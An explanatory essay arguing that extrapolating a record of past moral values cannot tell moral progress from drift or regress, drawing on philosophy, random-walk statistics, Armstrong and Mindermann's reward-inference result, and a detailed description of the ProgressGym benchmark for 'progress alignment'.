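# Why extrapolating moral trends cannot separate moral progress from drift or regress

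## How values change, and why an AI designer would extrapolate the change

Moral values change over time. Two centuries ago, slavery supported the American economy, women could not vote, and people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely, as Sauer, Blunden and colleagues note in *Moral progress* (2021), a survey of the philosophical literature. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, argue that today's values probably contain errors too, and that an AI system that copies them will carry the errors forward. They therefore propose that AI systems should follow changes in values, or even anticipate them. To anticipate them, a designer needs a value trajectory, a record of what a population valued at successive times, drawn from surveys, texts or laws. The designer fits a rule to this record and then extrapolates,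 continuing the rule past the last observation. The objection is that the record shows which way values moved, but not whether the change was good.

### How present judgements enter a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust its behaviour, and most methods for this use human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A reward model learns to score answers in line with the raters' choices, and the developer tunes the language model until its answers earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons. Constitutional AI replaces many of the individual ratings with a written list of principles, which the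 model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, but the people who write the principles, like the raters, are living today.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a model that maximises the approval of a pool of raters may still fall short of justice. A discriminatory policy does not become just by being popular. A developer who trained a model to resist a popular prejudice would face the opposite complaint, that the model fails to represent human values.

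A system trained in 1800 to fit average approval would have treated slavery as acceptable. Opponents of slavery were already campaigning in Britain and the United States, but the system would have followed the prevailing view, and nobody would have hired enslaved people as raters.

Nobody can recruit raters from 1800, but several groups have trained models only on old text, which give a rough idea of the result. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930. Both models completed twelve sentences on contested moral issues, including contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work. They took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie completed a sentence about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

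The ten out of twelve can't be used to estimate how far morality in general has moved, because the researchers deliberately chose contested items. GPT-5.5's trial answers were also noncommittal in 94 of 300 cases, so the researchers forced it to pick a side. Old text is also an imperfect record of old opinion. Yakura and colleagues found that Talkie's verdicts matched the earliest available poll results on only five of the eight items that came from Gallup's archive, and those polls were later than Talkie's text.

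Whether a model expresses the prejudices of its period also depends on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When its developers gave the models a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smallest continued with a hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral news opening, continued with a birth notice.

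The second stage of training matters as much as the text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Language Model from 1913* that ordinary instruction data brings modern language and habits of response back into a historical model, so they took their model's example answers from documents older than 1913. In the same way, the judgements used at this stage give a current system the values of the period they come from.

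### Value lock-in, and following or forecasting as the remedy

Human societies have had some protection against their own errors, since people argue, die and leave the world to children who think differently. Value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values, errors included, would remove that protection. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one route to lock-in, in which language models learn contemporary blind spots from human data and then reinforce them in the very large numbers of people they serve as tutors, assistants and companions.

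Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how near-term events could fix the long-run future, describes a more distant route to value lock-in. Moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much control over their moral views. Once people can design the minds that come after them, they can make those minds conform to current moral norms. The essay takes its definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller set and will very probably never adopt any from outside it.

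Lock-in in this sense still allows values to change. Forethought counts values that include a procedure for their own revision among those that could persist. A society that used one fixed forecasting rule to revise its moral values could therefore lock itself in even as its stated opinions kept changing.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says that humanity's moral development is probably incomplete, and proposes AI systems that do research in moral philosophy so that better values are available before powerful AI spreads the existing ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends systems that respond to evolving moral views, but warns in the same passage that letting AI goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. To follow both parts of this advice, a developer has to know which changes in moral opinion correct an error.

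The simplest way to keep a model responsive to changing values is to retrain it regularly on fresh judgements, but it will always lag behind them. Suppose surveys find 20 per cent of a population in favour of a reform in one decade, 30 per cent in the next and 40 per cent in the third. A system that follows opinion would still reflect the majority's opposition in the third decade. Extending the trend in a straight line gives 50 per cent for the following decade and 60 for the one after, so a system that forecasts opinion could favour the reform before most people do. Qiu and colleagues, who built ProgressGym to test both approaches on historical text, think that following opinion alone tends to reinforce the status quo.

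A forecast made in 1800 by extending the growth of antislavery opinion would have come closer to what people now think right than any poll of the day. This makes forecasting look attractive in hindsight, but the example works because we already know that abolition was an improvement.

### Progress, regress and drift

Moral progress is a change in values or practices that makes them morally better, such as the abolition of slavery. Moral regress is a change that makes them worse, as when the southern American states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices between 1890 and 1908 to take the vote from most of the Black men who had gained it after the Civil War. Undirected drift is change with no persistent direction, as when opinion shifts back and forth on whether a respectable man wears a beard. (Statisticians use "drift" for the opposite, a steady trend.) Of the three, only drift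 can be identified from the pattern of change over time, because calling a steady change progress or regress requires an evaluative standard that ranks some values above others.

Sauer and colleagues describe a type of moral progress called "proper demoralization", in which people stop condemning something harmless, such as interracial marriage or lending money at interest. Another type is "proper moralization", in which people start to condemn something they had wrongly treated as neutral, such as sexism at work. A society can improve by condemning less or by condemning more, so we cannot tell improvement from decline by counting what it condemns. We also need a moral standard to judge whether each change is "proper".

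Preference data record which answer raters ranked higher, but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that models built on preferences alone make the turn from accepting slavery to rejecting it look like an arbitrary shift, because they contain none of the principles that justified it.

Philosophers have proposed standards for judging whether a moral change is progress. Peter Singer asks whether it widens the circle of beings who receive moral concern. Martha Nussbaum uses a list of ten capabilities that a government should secure for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Other theorists avoid choosing a standard and instead study how changes that nearly everyone now regards as progress came about. Critics object that this method presupposes the status quo, and the objection applies with some force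 to an AI designer who picks training examples in the same way.

### Beliefs and practices

A society's practices can improve without a change in its moral beliefs. European rates of murder and violence have fallen steeply since about 1450. According to Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose work Sauer and colleagues summarise, the main cause was states' growing ability to keep the peace, not a change in how much people wanted to kill each other. This decline counts as moral progress on a broad conception, which includes any morally desirable change. Buchanan and Powell prefer a narrow conception, which includes a change only if people's moral capacities, such as reasoning or sympathy, helped to bring it about. A tyrant's death from cancer, for example, may benefit millions but would not count as moral progress on the narrow conception.

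Beliefs can also change after practices do, and in many cases people adopted the progressive view only once the change was under way. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined the evidence on whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They found that the evidence supports none of the assumptions needed to claim that people generally reason their way to better values and then act on them.

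The choice of record therefore affects what a learner learns. Laws show official practices. Surveys show what people will tell an interviewer, and they reach back less than a century. Texts go back much further but show the views of people who got into print. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian looked at the personas that Talkie produces and found physicians, journalists, gentlemen and compositors, including a surprising number of Londoners. A trend in such text may reflect a change in who was publishing as much as a change in what people believed.

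### Three views of what progress is

Any standard for evaluating values depends on a view about what makes one set of values better than another. Moral realists hold that some things are objectively good or bad, whatever people believe about them, as MacAskill explains in *Better Futures* (2025). On this view, progress resembles discovery, and values improve as they come closer to the facts. A realist would look for the same signs that accompany discovery in other fields, where people with different starting points reach the same conclusion and the views that disappear are the ones that rested on bias or self-interest. The philosopher Michael Huemer interprets the worldwide shift towards liberal values as this kind of discovery, while Hopster argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that antirealism fits the history better. If realism is true and there has been progress,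 earlier generations were badly wrong about morality, and it is hard to see how the present generation could rule out being badly wrong too.

Constructivists define the right values without such facts, as the ones people would accept under suitable conditions, for example with good information and a willingness to justify themselves to each other. Edelman and colleagues describe several versions, including one in which a sound principle rests on reasons that no one could reasonably reject. Slavery fails this test because its defenders had no such reason to give the enslaved. Evidence of progress would be that a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or that people living under a new norm accept the reasons for it after thinking them through. This evidence is harder to collect than poll results because it concerns what people would accept, whereas a value trajectory records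 only what they did accept.

Some antirealists hold a simpler view, on which calling a change progress means that it moved towards the speaker's own values. The speaker can then easily check for progress by comparing the change with those values, but the verdict depends on who is speaking. The acceptance of interracial marriage since 1930 is a decline by the values in Talkie's text and an improvement by those of most readers today. On this view, neither side need be making a factual mistake. A designer would also learn nothing about the merits of a change from a forecast, since the designer's own values already supply the answer.

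Few antirealists would want to treat their present opinions as final, however. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences he or she would have after some ideal process of reflection. An antirealist of this kind looks for much the same evidence as a constructivist. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* notes that a realist and an antirealist could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are the truth. A designer may therefore be able to look for evidence of progress without first settling what morality is. Some cultural relativists would reject this search because they deny that anyone can compare the morality of different societies.

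For everyone else, the question is whether anything measurable in a value trajectory shows that a change is progress. If nothing does, the next question is whether a designer could add something that would.

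## Why a record of past values does not show which direction is better

A forecasting rule can continue a bad trend as easily as a good one. The objection to extrapolating values starts from this fact and has five steps:

1. A value trajectory records what a population valued at successive times. It does not record whether the population was right.
2. An extrapolation rule continues the pattern in the trajectory and uses no other information.
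3. For any pattern that a change for the better has produced, a change for the worse could have produced the same pattern.
4. The rule therefore extends good and bad changes in the same way.
5. A designer who wants to extend only the good ones needs an evaluative standard from somewhere other than the trajectory.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and the other two steps follow from them. Step 2 is plainly true of a line drawn through survey percentages. It is less clearly true of a language model, which is trained on much more than those percentages. Michael Huemer, who thinks long liberal trends track moral truth, would dispute step 3.

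This argument is about regress, and it holds however long the record is. Drift is a separate problem. A designer may mistake random wandering for a trend, but more data make that statistical error less likely. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, similarly distinguishes the question of what the criteria for moral progress are from the question of whether any developments have met them. A record of past values can help answer the second question once the criteria are settled.

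### Separating a trend from drift

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), Schwitzgebel sketches a test for drift. He pictures a culture's values as twenty-six quantities, each between −1 and +1, so that one society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If these quantities follow a random walk, with the direction of each step set by chance, no level should be hard to leave and no trend should last. If history instead bends towards the right values, societies should move towards particular levels wherever they start, with some setbacks, and then tend to stay there. Researchers could in principle distinguish these patterns by surveying many cultures over several centuries.

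A survey would have to run for a long time to distinguish a steady trend from chance, because random changes can add up to a large shift in opinion. Random steps partly cancel, so n of them typically move opinion by √n times the size of one step, while a steady trend moves it by n times its rate. Suppose support for some policy rises by an average of 1 point per survey, with additional random movements of about 3 points. After 9 surveys, the trend has contributed 9 points, and chance has typically contributed 9 as well. After 36 surveys, the trend has contributed 36 points and chance typically 18, which is roughly when a statistician would start to call the trend real. With a survey every two years, that takes 72 years.

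One of Schwitzgebel's readers raised the possibility of a random walk with momentum, in which a step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. Such a walk can keep going in one direction for a long time even if nothing favoured that direction at the start. If each random movement has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, chance moves opinion about three times as far over a long series as it would if the movements were independent, and the same test needs about nine times as many surveys.

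Schwitzgebel responds by comparing societies, since momentum should carry some of them one way and some the other. But societies imitate each other, so ten countries that move together are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Data can still provide evidence against drift, and many trends in survey answers do persist for decades.

A trend that passes this test may still have nothing to do with morality. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) gives the example of neckties, which were once rare and are now worn in a dozen civilisations, though nobody concludes that they are objectively correct. In a note added to his essay, Schwitzgebel credits Francois Kammerer with the suggestion that the dominance of capitalism may give history a direction, though not a moral one. A reader suggested that societies with wider solidarity outcompete those with narrower solidarity. Any of these processes could produce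 a lasting trend. A value can also be hard to abandon because the people who hold it punish dissent.

### The mirror example

Suppose that pollsters in two countries ask whether members of a religious minority may hold public office. Over three decades, support rises from 20 to 35 to 50 per cent in country A and falls from 80 to 65 to 50 per cent in country B. Extending a straight line through each country's figures gives 65 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B in the fourth decade. Most readers would call A's change progress and B's regress, but both forecasts come from the same rule.

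Support for the minority's right is now at 50 per cent in both countries. A system that copied present opinion would treat the question as evenly divided in both. A system that acted on the forecasts would favour the right in A and favour taking it away in B, so in B extrapolation would do more harm than copying.

A more sophisticated curve has the same problem. Each of B's figures is 100 minus A's, and so is the straight-line forecast for B. Forecasters often prefer a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 100 per cent. Fitted to the same figures, it gives about 67 per cent for A and 33 for B, which again add up to 100. The two forecasts will add up to 100 under any rule that treats support and opposition alike.

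A rule that extends rising lines and ignores falling ones would give results that depend on how the pollsters worded their question. If they had asked instead whether the law should bar the minority from office, Country A's figures would be 80, 65 and 50, and the rule would ignore the same change that it had extended before. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which answer counts as "up", and that decision is already an evaluative standard.

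Let V be a standard on which more support for the minority's right is better, so that country A's change scores +30. On the opposite standard, −V, the same change scores −30. Both standards use the same figures and differ only in whether the change counts as good. The assumption that societies generally improve, so that whatever has been rising must be good, selects V in country A. In country B, where support fell, it selects −V, and a designer who relies on it must conclude that excluding the minority is an improvement there.

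### Wants and their opposites

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a closely related result about individuals. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, a numerical score for how much they want each outcome. People make mistakes, so the machine must also infer a planner, the process that turns the person's wants into actions. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the behaviour, then p(R) = π.

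The opposite planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. If −p is given the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A woman who walks to a café every morning may like coffee and choose sensibly, or she may dislike coffee and reliably choose what she dislikes. Her behaviour is the same either way, so watching her for longer doesn't show which is true. The ambiguity remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

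The perverse explanation looks contrived, and we might expect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because two minus signs add very little to a program. (The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could make any chosen explanation short.)

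Some of the simplest explanations of the woman's behavior are absurd. In one, she wants nothing and would act the same way no matter what she wanted. In another, she wants to do everything she does and has never made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than these because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. Describing overconfidence alone would take many numbers.

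Because of this ambiguity, a machine that cannot rule out any reward function has no safe course of action. Regret is how much worse a course of action turns out than the best available one. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

In the case of moral change, a society's way of changing its values takes the place of the planner, and an evaluative standard V takes the place of the reward function. A society that moves towards what is good by V leaves the same record as one that moves away from what is good by −V, because the minus signs cancel as they do in the theorem. This is only an analogy, since the theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment.

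Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can know what others want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The two think this is because people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which don't come from observation alone. A machine could start from a few such assumptions and learn the rest from data.

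The assumption that the woman in the café generally chooses what she likes is easy to accept, since hardly anyone reliably chooses what they dislike. The matching assumption that societies generally move towards the good is much more doubtful. A norm can spread because it suits powerful people, or because the groups that hold it win wars.

### The endpoint illusion

Even under pure drift, a society's values would seem to come steadily closer to the ones it now thinks right, which is the pattern in history that many people would cite to defend the assumption. We can treat a society's values as the coordinates of a point that takes T random steps and ends at today's values. After t steps, the gap between the society's position and its final one is the sum of the remaining T − t steps. If the steps are independent and favour no direction, the products of different steps average out to zero when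 we square this sum. If the expected squared length of one step is s², the expected squared distance to the final point is therefore (T − t)s², which shrinks steadily to zero as t approaches T.

For a walk of 100 steps, each of length 1, the typical distance is the square root of the expected squared distance.

| Steps taken | Steps remaining | Expected squared distance to the last point | Typical distance |
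|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walk also appears to approach its endpoint faster over time. Its typical distance from the endpoint falls by 1.3 in the first quarter of the walk and by 5 in the last, so an impression that moral progress has accelerated is not evidence against drift.

If a single value changes at random, it may cross its final value several times before the end, which would make the change look less like progress. With many values, the irregularities tend to average out. If the steps follow a bell curve and have d independent components of equal size, the squared distance from the final values typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about √(2/d), which is 141 per cent for one value and 28 per cent for Schwitzgebel's twenty-six.

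Someone who lived at the start of the same walk would see the opposite. After t steps, the expected squared distance from the starting values is ts², so this person would see later generations move further and further from their own values and would call the whole history a decline. People alive today are at the start of the next stretch, and after k more steps the expected squared distance from their values is ks². A designer who took the past movement toward today's values for progress, and expected it to continue, would expect improvement while drift moved values away from the designer's own.

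The illusion of progress arises when we measure past values by their distance from present ones. Survey percentages aren't measured relative to present values, so a line fitted to them avoids this problem. But the choice of questions can reintroduce it. If a researcher picks issues on which nearly everyone now agrees, each series will end near one extreme. On average, such series will have moved towards that extreme even if each one changed at random.

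*Value evolution*, a forum discussion, challenges readers to describe a possible history that would have left us thinking the values of several centuries ago were better than today's. If almost any history would have left people satisfied with the values they ended up with, our own satisfaction is little evidence that our values have improved. People do complain of moral decline, but usually because others fall short of values the complainers still hold.

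In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes ethics that has "improved" from ethics that has merely "changed". By moral progress he means changes that the reader, on reflection, would call improvements, and he expects most readers to count the growing acceptance of homosexuality as one. This definition avoids the circularity of treating whatever changes occur as progress, but it relies on the reader to supply the standard.

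A commenter in the forum discussion of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* illustrated the illusion with a graph of random walks in many dimensions, each plotted by its distance from its ten-thousandth point. The commenter didn't believe that values really change at random, and granted that some past changes were good, but worried about the process behind them. Suppose that ideas now spread mainly because they sound kind and feel good to believe. That process might first bring greater acceptance of gay people, and later favour policies that sound kind over policies that help people. Past changes would then be poor evidence about whether the next one will be good, even if we were certain that they were improvements.

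### Changes that help people and values that wander

Stuart Armstrong, the co-author of the result about reward functions, thinks that values have both improved over the last few centuries and moved closer to our own. In the clearest cases of progress, such as the decline of slavery, people who had been treated badly came to be treated better. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone in history would have agreed that it is better for someone to be free if they would benefit from it and society would lose nothing. Defenders of slavery relied on the claim that some people were better off enslaved, which was almost always false, or on the claim that slavery benefited others enough to justify it. Armstrong expects this kind of improvement to continue as knowledge and resources grow.

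Armstrong contrasts these cases with values that have no clear better direction. People in many past societies would be appalled at how rarely we see our second cousins, and would despise us for leaving insults to the courts instead of defending our own honour. Honesty conflicts with tact, and pride with humility, and different cultures have balanced them differently. He sees no reason to think the balance is improving, and he expects our descendants to move further from ours.

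Commenters objected that people also valued slavery and racism as ends in themselves. On an antirealist view, an owner who gave his own welfare more weight than that of the people he enslaved was not making a factual mistake. Some people also defended slavery for reasons other than its economic benefits. In the months before the American Civil War, advocates of secession told white Southerners who owned no slaves that they would lose their superior rank if slavery were abolished. One advocate said that Mississippi would rather see its white population die than live as the equals of Black people. Another commenter described abolition as a transfer from would-be owners to the people they would have enslaved.

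Armstrong conceded that racism can become a value in its own right, perhaps after starting as an excuse for something else. But he argued that someone who thinks families should stay close can want this for other people's families too, and he could find nothing comparable in the wish to own slaves.

The difference is real and gives a good reason to regret the loss of family ties more than the loss of slavery. But it relies on a moral principle, roughly that a value deserves more respect if its holder can extend it to everyone. Calling abolition a benefit also relies on a principle, that the freedom of the enslaved counts for more than the rank of their owners. A statistical test could not replace these principles. In many countries extended families have lost importance over several generations, and duelling has nearly vanished. Those trends may be as steady as the decline of slavery, and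 a forecasting rule would extend all of them.

### Hume, Moore and Popper

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he meant that facts alone never entail a moral conclusion. Suppose somebody reasons that support for the minority's right has risen to 50 per cent and will soon reach 65, so the minority should have the right. This reasoning needs a further premise, such as that whatever gains support is right. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it applied to country B.

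Extrapolating past values would not show which direction is better even if enough observation could settle moral questions. Some philosophers think it could. They reject Hume's gap and hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about how well people's lives go. But a value trajectory records what people approved of, not how well their lives went.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Hume's gap to current methods of training AI. Preference data don't record the rater's reason, which may be an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the model. Developers sometimes respond by assuming that people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes, and using the data to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a moral commitment, though it is presented as a modelling choice.

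He mainly criticises fixed specifications, which are sets of values that stop changing in response to the process they govern. He favours a system that keeps revising its values through interaction with the world, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. Extrapolation does not qualify, even though its forecasts change as new surveys come in, because new surveys are more of the same kind of data. They keep a system up to date with public opinion but do not help it tell whether opinion is improving.

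In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Herbert Spencer, who had applied ideas of evolution to ethics and often wrote as if more evolved conduct were better. Moore replied that "more evolved" and "better" mean different things. The fittest are only those best suited to survive, and they need not be the best in any other respect. Evolution might lead towards better conduct, but we would have to know what makes conduct good before we could tell. Moore noticed that Spencer also appealed to pleasure, which is a standard that doesn't rely on the direction of evolution. Moore's criticism applies to the forecasting rule if we replace "more evolved" with "increasingly popular".

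The closest precedent is Karl Popper's attack on "moral futurism", the view that the right morality is the one that will prevail, in chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He found this view in Karl Marx, who expected the working class to win, and its morality with it. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Popper saw little difference between this view and the one he attributed to Hegel, that might is right. Marx's version justified the standards of whoever would hold power later instead of those of the existing state. Popper answered that whether to adopt the morality of the future is itself a moral question, which no knowledge of the future can settle. For example, someone who foresees the return of slavery may decide to resist it.

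Popper also doubted that anyone could have such knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that history contains trends, including trends towards freedom and equality, but held that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. A pandemic, or a technology that helps authoritarian governments, could end one. He also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting an idea requires already having it. If moral progress depends partly on new ideas, a forecast based on past opinions will miss some of it.

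According to Lütge's *Popper's Ethics*, Popper held that norms do not follow from facts, but that there are still criteria for telling better moralities from worse, and that people can make moral progress through experience.

### Progress towards a fixed objective

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a mathematical definition of moral progress that shows where the standard for judging progress enters. They begin with a welfare function U, which assigns a number to each possible state of everyone who matters morally. The moral value of a course of action is the sum, over all future times t, of γᵗU(s(t)), where s(t) is the state at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later times less weight. An ideal agent with unlimited resources would choose the course with the highest sum.

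Real agents can't do this, because they lump people together or leave them out, and they look only so far ahead. Moral regret is the resulting loss compared with the ideal agent's choice. People make moral progress when they reduce this regret with the resources they have, or when better institutions and technology let them consider more. An official planning a dam might at first consider only the town it will supply, and later also consider the villages it will flood. By this definition, the official has made progress if U gives weight to the villagers.

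That proviso matters because replacing U with −U turns the official's better plan into a worse one. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not argue for any particular values, and they define progress as better performance relative to a fixed moral objective. Their definition suits changes in how well people pursue an aim they already have. But a value trajectory often records changes in the aims themselves, and we cannot use the definition to judge those changes until somebody has chosen U.

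### Does it help that a language model reads the content?

The best reply for supporters of extrapolation is that a language model, unlike a curve, also uses information about what the percentages represent. It might well predict that the rise in country A will continue but that support for the minority's right in country B will recover. Because these forecasts would not mirror each other, step 2 of the argument would be false of the model, and step 4 would no longer follow.

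The difference comes from the content of the question. If the question concerns only "policy K", the model has little besides the numbers to work with, and we should expect roughly mirrored forecasts again. If the question names the actual policy, the model can also draw on what it has read about similar disputes, including how they turned out in other countries and periods. Those outcomes are part of a larger value trajectory, which also has a mirror image.

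The rest consists of judgements. Historians have called the exclusion of religious minorities an injustice and its end a reform, and teachers and journalists have repeated these judgements. If the supporters of exclusion had won the disputes and written the histories, a model trained on the resulting texts would predict that exclusion would spread and call that a reform. Talkie's disagreements with GPT-5.5 showed that real models already differ in this way.

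The symmetry is broken, then, by verdicts that people had already written into the training text. Those verdicts may be good, but a model that relies on them reproduces its sources' opinion that a change was progress, rather than inferring this from the trend. Recent sources, like us, judge the past by the values it led to. On a new question that writers have not yet judged, the model would have only older verdicts on other questions to draw on.

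One difficulty with the imaginary library is that memoirs can't be mirrored the way surveys can. Subtracting each figure from 100 reverses a survey, but the librarian would have to falsify the memoirs of people who escaped from slavery to turn their accounts of whippings and divided families into accounts of contentment. Real text contains evidence about who suffered under each arrangement, and this evidence doesn't reverse when public opinion does. A model that used it would have information relevant to progress that no series of percentages contains.

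Even this evidence supports a moral conclusion only if we also assume that those people's suffering matters. Many slaveholders had seen the whippings, and some had ordered them. Most people today readily accept this assumption, and a designer would be right to build it in. The designer would then have a reason to reject country B's trend that doesn't depend on whether support for the minority was rising or falling.

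## ProgressGym: learning from nine centuries of text

In 2024 Qiu and colleagues turned the proposal to extrapolate values into working software called ProgressGym. They introduced the term "progress alignment" for training methods that learn from history how moral progress happens and then continue it in an AI system. ProgressGym lets researchers try such methods by providing historical text, language models that stand in for the people of each century, a questionnaire for measuring values, and three scored tasks. It was the first technical statement of the programme, and Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory.

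### The text and the models

The text dates from 1221 to 2022 and fills 38 gigabytes. It comes from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, Early English Books Online and the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents. The Pile of Law supplies 1.75 million of the 1.83 million documents and about two thirds of the characters, and none of its documents predate 1710. Differences between the seventeenth- and nineteenth-century texts may therefore reflect a move from printed books to legal papers. Qiu and colleagues list such changes in composition as a limitation, along with the lack of cultural diversity, since 99.94 per cent of the text is in English.

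Scans of old books contain many errors, so the researchers used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to clean the text. They also instructed it to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English, so some of the "medieval" text is a modern model's paraphrase.

They then took Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, and continued its training on the documents of one century at a time. This produced eighteen models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. Unlike Talkie, ProgressGym's thirteenth-century model therefore keeps much of what Llama 3 learned from the modern internet. Its answer to a question about God and the King was a statement that could appear in a modern encyclopedia, that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God".

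ProgressGym also measured a few trends directly in the text. GPT-4 rated sample passages for religion, democracy and three other themes, and a statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. The ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. A forecaster in 1600 who extrapolated the earlier rise would have been badly wrong.

### Nineteen numbers for a century's values

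ProgressGym compares models' values using a questionnaire of 5,104 questions, expanded from 1,868 existing ones with the help of language models. The answers yield nineteen numbers. Ten measure how closely a model keeps to rules such as not killing, not deceiving and doing one's duty. Five measure how much weight it gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and four measure its leaning towards traditional, modern, post-modern and "integrated" worldviews. One question asks whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Another, which seems ill-suited to a model representing the thirteenth century, concerns a university student who has missed a graded assignment and could invent a family tragedy as an excuse.

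The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. It equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions, even if every number in one list is twice as large as in the other. When all the numbers are positive, it can also stay high for different priorities. If one century scores 0.9 on loyalty and 0.5 on fairness, and another scores the reverse, their similarity on these two dimensions is still 0.85.

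### Following, predicting and coevolving

Each task moves through the centuries in order. At every step, the AI system being tested questions that century's model, which stands in for the public, and learns from its answers.

The follow task scores the system's similarity to the current century, summed over the steps, with a maximum of 8. The predict task scores similarity to later centuries, with a maximum of 45. In the coevolve task, the system also influences the public. The software trains a simulated population first on the answers of the next century's model, to represent ordinary historical change, and then on the AI system's answers, to represent its influence. According to PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, the documentation of the scoring code, this task compares the simulated history with the actual one. Actual history is therefore the standard for judging the AI's influence.

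Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each century's preferences as they arrive, the approach described as following in the first section. "Extrapolative" methods forecast the preferences of a later century and train on the forecast. Both kinds can use RLHF or DPO, and can build on the previous step's system ("iterative") or start again from the original one ("independent").

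### The extrapolation rule

The forecasts are calculated from repeated differences. Suppose support for some reform stands at 20, 30 and 45 per cent in three successive centuries. The first differences are 10 and 15, and the second difference, the change between those two, is 5. The forecast follows from assuming that the differences at one of these levels will be zero from now on.

In the paper's main text, the rule is ∇ᴹω = 0, where ω is the preference data and ∇ᴹ means taking differences M times. For M = 1 this sets the first difference to zero, so support stays at 45 per cent for ever, which is following rather than extrapolation. The theorem in the appendix instead uses a polynomial of degree M that passes through the last M + 1 observations. For M = 1 this is a straight line, which requires the second difference to be zero, and in general the rule should be ∇ᴹ⁺¹ω = 0.

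| Curve | M in the theorem | Difference set to zero | Next century | Century after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | First | 45 | 45 |
| Straight line | 1 | Second | 60 | 75 |
| Quadratic | 2 | Third | 65 | 90 |

The appendix repeats the main text's formula in its instructions and its proof, so the paper is inconsistent. But the authors contrast their M = 1 method with "mere following" and equate following with M = 0, which fits the theorem. The theorem's convention is therefore the one used below. (The quadratic curve reaches 120 per cent in the third century, a reminder that polynomials know nothing about percentages.)

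ProgressGym applies the rule to individual answers rather than to percentages. Each question has two possible answers, and the preference of each century's model is recorded as +1 for the first or −1 for the second. A forecast may be a larger number, which the researchers treat as a stronger preference by putting that many copies of the comparison into the training data, up to five. Apart from the limit, this is equivalent to extrapolating the quantity that RLHF or DPO optimises, so it needs no new training algorithm.

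If a preference is −1 and then +1 in the last two centuries, the straight line gives +3 for the next century. The training data then contain three copies of this newly changed preference, but only one copy of a preference that has stayed at +1 for centuries.

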